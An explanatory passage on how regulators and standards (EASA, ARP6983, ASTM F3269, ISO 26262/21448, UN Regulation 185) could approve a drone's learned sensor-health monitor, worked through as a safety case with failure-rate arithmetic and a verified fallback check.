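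EASA states in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, after approval, organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA's proposal also limits how critical a learned system's function may be. It rules out learning during operation, but developers may retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change process. If the drone's monitor were retrained, it would need new evidence that its miss rate is still acceptable.

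Monitoring the fleet can take a long time to reveal an error in that rate. Suppose 1,000 drones with the better sensor each fly 1,000 hours a year, and the fleet has about ten sensor failures a year. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of failures instead of the approved 1 per cent, there is still a 35 per cent chance ($0.9^{10}$) that it misses none in the first year. Finding any misses also requires the operator to inspect sensors after flights in which the monitor raised no alarm.

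The November proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). A drone that decides to land without a person able to intervene would probably count as Level 3, advanced automation. EASA (2026) addressed that level in a draft of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. A concept paper is not binding, so the drone's developers can use it to prepare evidence but cannot obtain a certificate by complying with it.

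For Level 3, mefby describes two forms of oversight in the draft. A remote person may intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent technical system may act as the overseer. The remote person depends on the alert, so if the health monitor did not raise one, the human check would not happen either.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035 and expects approvals in 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

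### The draft standard for learned components

Regulators often let industry standards supply the detail. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing one for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Their committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2025.

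The 2025 draft covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It applies only up to level C, so developers cannot use the standard for a learned component that the safety assessment assigns to level A or B. The first issue also excludes reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on it for June 2027.

If it is hazardous for the drone to continue with a failed sensor, the monitor may need level B, which the draft standard does not cover. The draft does cover the monitor if the effect is only major, but in that case the better sensor already meets the target without it. The standard would therefore be most useful for this drone if engineers could divide the safety task between a learned monitor and something simpler.

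### The FAA and run-time assurance

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) describe the FAA's and EASA's emerging approaches as complementary but different. They recommend changes that could lead to formal harmonisation or, failing that, let the two approaches coexist. Until then, a manufacturer seeking approval from both agencies may have to present its evidence in two forms.

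The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry practice for aircraft with complex functions, describes run-time assurance, which generalizes the Simplex architecture. Under this practice, developers may use a complex function that is not fully assured if they assure the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level that the hazard requires.

A learned controller fits this arrangement easily, but a learned health monitor fits less well. If the health monitor is the only component that can trigger a landing, it is the safety monitor, and the practice gives no reason to require less evidence for it. Engineers can treat it as the complex function only if they add a separate check that they can verify by conventional means.

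### Standards for road vehicles

Three road-vehicle standards cover different parts of the problem:

- ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and whether people can control the outcome. The rating leads to a level from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of aviation).
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Engineers look for conditions that expose a limit of the design, such as glare or a partly hidden person, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they do not yet know about.
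- UL 4600 asks for a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the case has to address but sets no numerical pass mark for safety.

A drone developer who borrowed these standards would apply ISO 26262 to a broken navigation sensor and ISO 21448 to a monitor that cannot recognise that failure in fog. Cruise's collision falls mainly under ISO 21448, because investigators found no hardware or software failure.

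The first UN regulation for fully driverless vehicles combines these ideas. The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but the vote did not complete its legal adoption. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) states that Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of the participating parties object within six months, which gives them until the end of January 2027.

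According to UN News (2026), manufacturers' main duties are to operate an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road. A related draft from January also requires the vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Such rules can cover situations that no fixed test list includes, but approval depends more on the assessor's judgement.

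GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from May that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording fits Koopman's objection to the word "minimal", although the summary gives no reason for the change. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises another set of amendments, which includes a description of how the system responds to failures, for example through fallback, redundancy or withdrawal of automated functions. For a car like Cruise's, that description would have to explain when pulling over is worse than staying where it is.

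### A safety case for the drone

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Writing out the argument shows where it relies on something other than evidence.

Suppose the drone's top claim is that, on approved routes and in clear weather, it selects "continue" with a failed navigation sensor less than once in ten million flight hours. The drone has the better sensor and a learned monitor. Its developers could argue as follows:

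| Claim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis includes every important cause | Fault tree, accident and incident records | Nobody has overlooked a cause |
| The sensor fails at most once in 100,000 hours | Bench tests, service records | The tests resemble real use |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of failures | 300 injected faults without a miss | The injected faults represent real ones |
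| The selector always lands after an alarm | Formal proof, software tests | The proof matches the installed program |
| The drone can land safely from anywhere on the route | Reachability proof, flight tests | The models of wind, ground and people are good enough |
| The drone flies only in approved conditions | Weather checks, route limits | The list of conditions includes those that matter |
| The first six claims stay true in service | Inspections, fault reports, change control | The operator would notice a problem in time |

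Multiplying the sensor's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the top claim's figure of $10^{-7}$ per hour. If the selector and landing claims hold, an alarm leads to a safe outcome. The other claims must hold for the calculation to apply to real flights. The selector claim has the strongest evidence and depends least on judgement. The claims about completeness and representative faults depend most on judgement, and better proofs of the selector would not strengthen them.

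If an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each of the seven judgements, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 7 per cent. A wrong judgement would not necessarily cause an accident, but it would leave the calculated $10^{-7}$ unsupported.

Safety cases are also prone to bias because the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards and that a widespread belief that the aircraft was already safe had undermined the work. An independent assessor can counter this bias by looking for evidence against each claim, for example by testing faults that the developers did not inject.

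### Accepting a learned monitor with a verified fallback

The best argument for acceptance depends on how engineers connect the parts. Suppose the drone also has a simple, verified check that compares two position estimates and triggers a landing if they differ too much. The learned monitor can trigger a landing too, but it cannot cancel one. A failed sensor then goes unnoticed only if both stay silent, so

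$$P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; P(\text{simple check misses})$$

This holds no matter how badly the network behaves, as long as it cannot interfere with the simple check. The network can only reduce the number of missed failures, and an authority could approve the drone based on the simple check alone.

If the simple check misses 10 per cent of failures, the risk with the better sensor is $10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the target for hazardous failure conditions, so the developers also need credit for the learned monitor. If the learned monitor misses 5 per cent of failures, independently of the simple check, the two together miss 0.5 per cent and the risk falls to $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which meets the target. If the simple check also misses every failure that the learned monitor misses, the two together miss 5 per cent and the risk is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which does not meet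 the target.

Engineers can test this by injecting only faults that the simple check misses. The network has to detect 90 per cent of them, and 29 detections in 29 independent trials would support that with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the network as the sole monitor against a 1 per cent limit would take many more trials. The injected faults still have to represent those that escape the simple check in service, which may be the most unusual ones.

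ARP4754, aviation's guideline for system development, similarly lets developers divide rigour between two independent channels. If a failure would be catastrophic, they may build one channel to level A and the other to level C. A learned monitor at level C could therefore come within the scope of the draft ARP6983. The developers would have to show that the two channels share no important cause of failure, such as a power supply or faulty position data.

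According to Mefby, EASA's draft also allows a learned system's required assurance level to fall by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction has limits and never applies to the most catastrophic failures. Rejecting an imperfect monitor can lead to deaths if the drone would otherwise fly without one. But the developers would need evidence of an overall benefit after counting any harm from unnecessary landings.

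False alarms can cause substantial harm by forcing unplanned landings. With the original monitor, they end about 17 per cent of ten-step flights. If one unplanned landing in 10,000 seriously injures someone and a flight takes half an hour, the risk of serious injury is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 340 times the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures. Verifying the landing controller would not solve this if the danger comes from landing where people are present. The operator would need safer landing sites or a monitor with far fewer false alarms.

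The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects more broadly in Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The simple check partly answers this objection, since investigators could follow its decisions after an accident. But it does not show why the network stayed silent, which investigators might need to know to prevent a repeat.

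On balance, an authority has good reason to accept a learned monitor if it can only trigger landings beyond those triggered by an adequate simple check, and if the drone can land safely throughout its operating domain. The case is much weaker when the learned monitor is the only trigger for the fallback landing and a miss could kill someone, because even a verified landing controller gives no protection if it isn't triggered.
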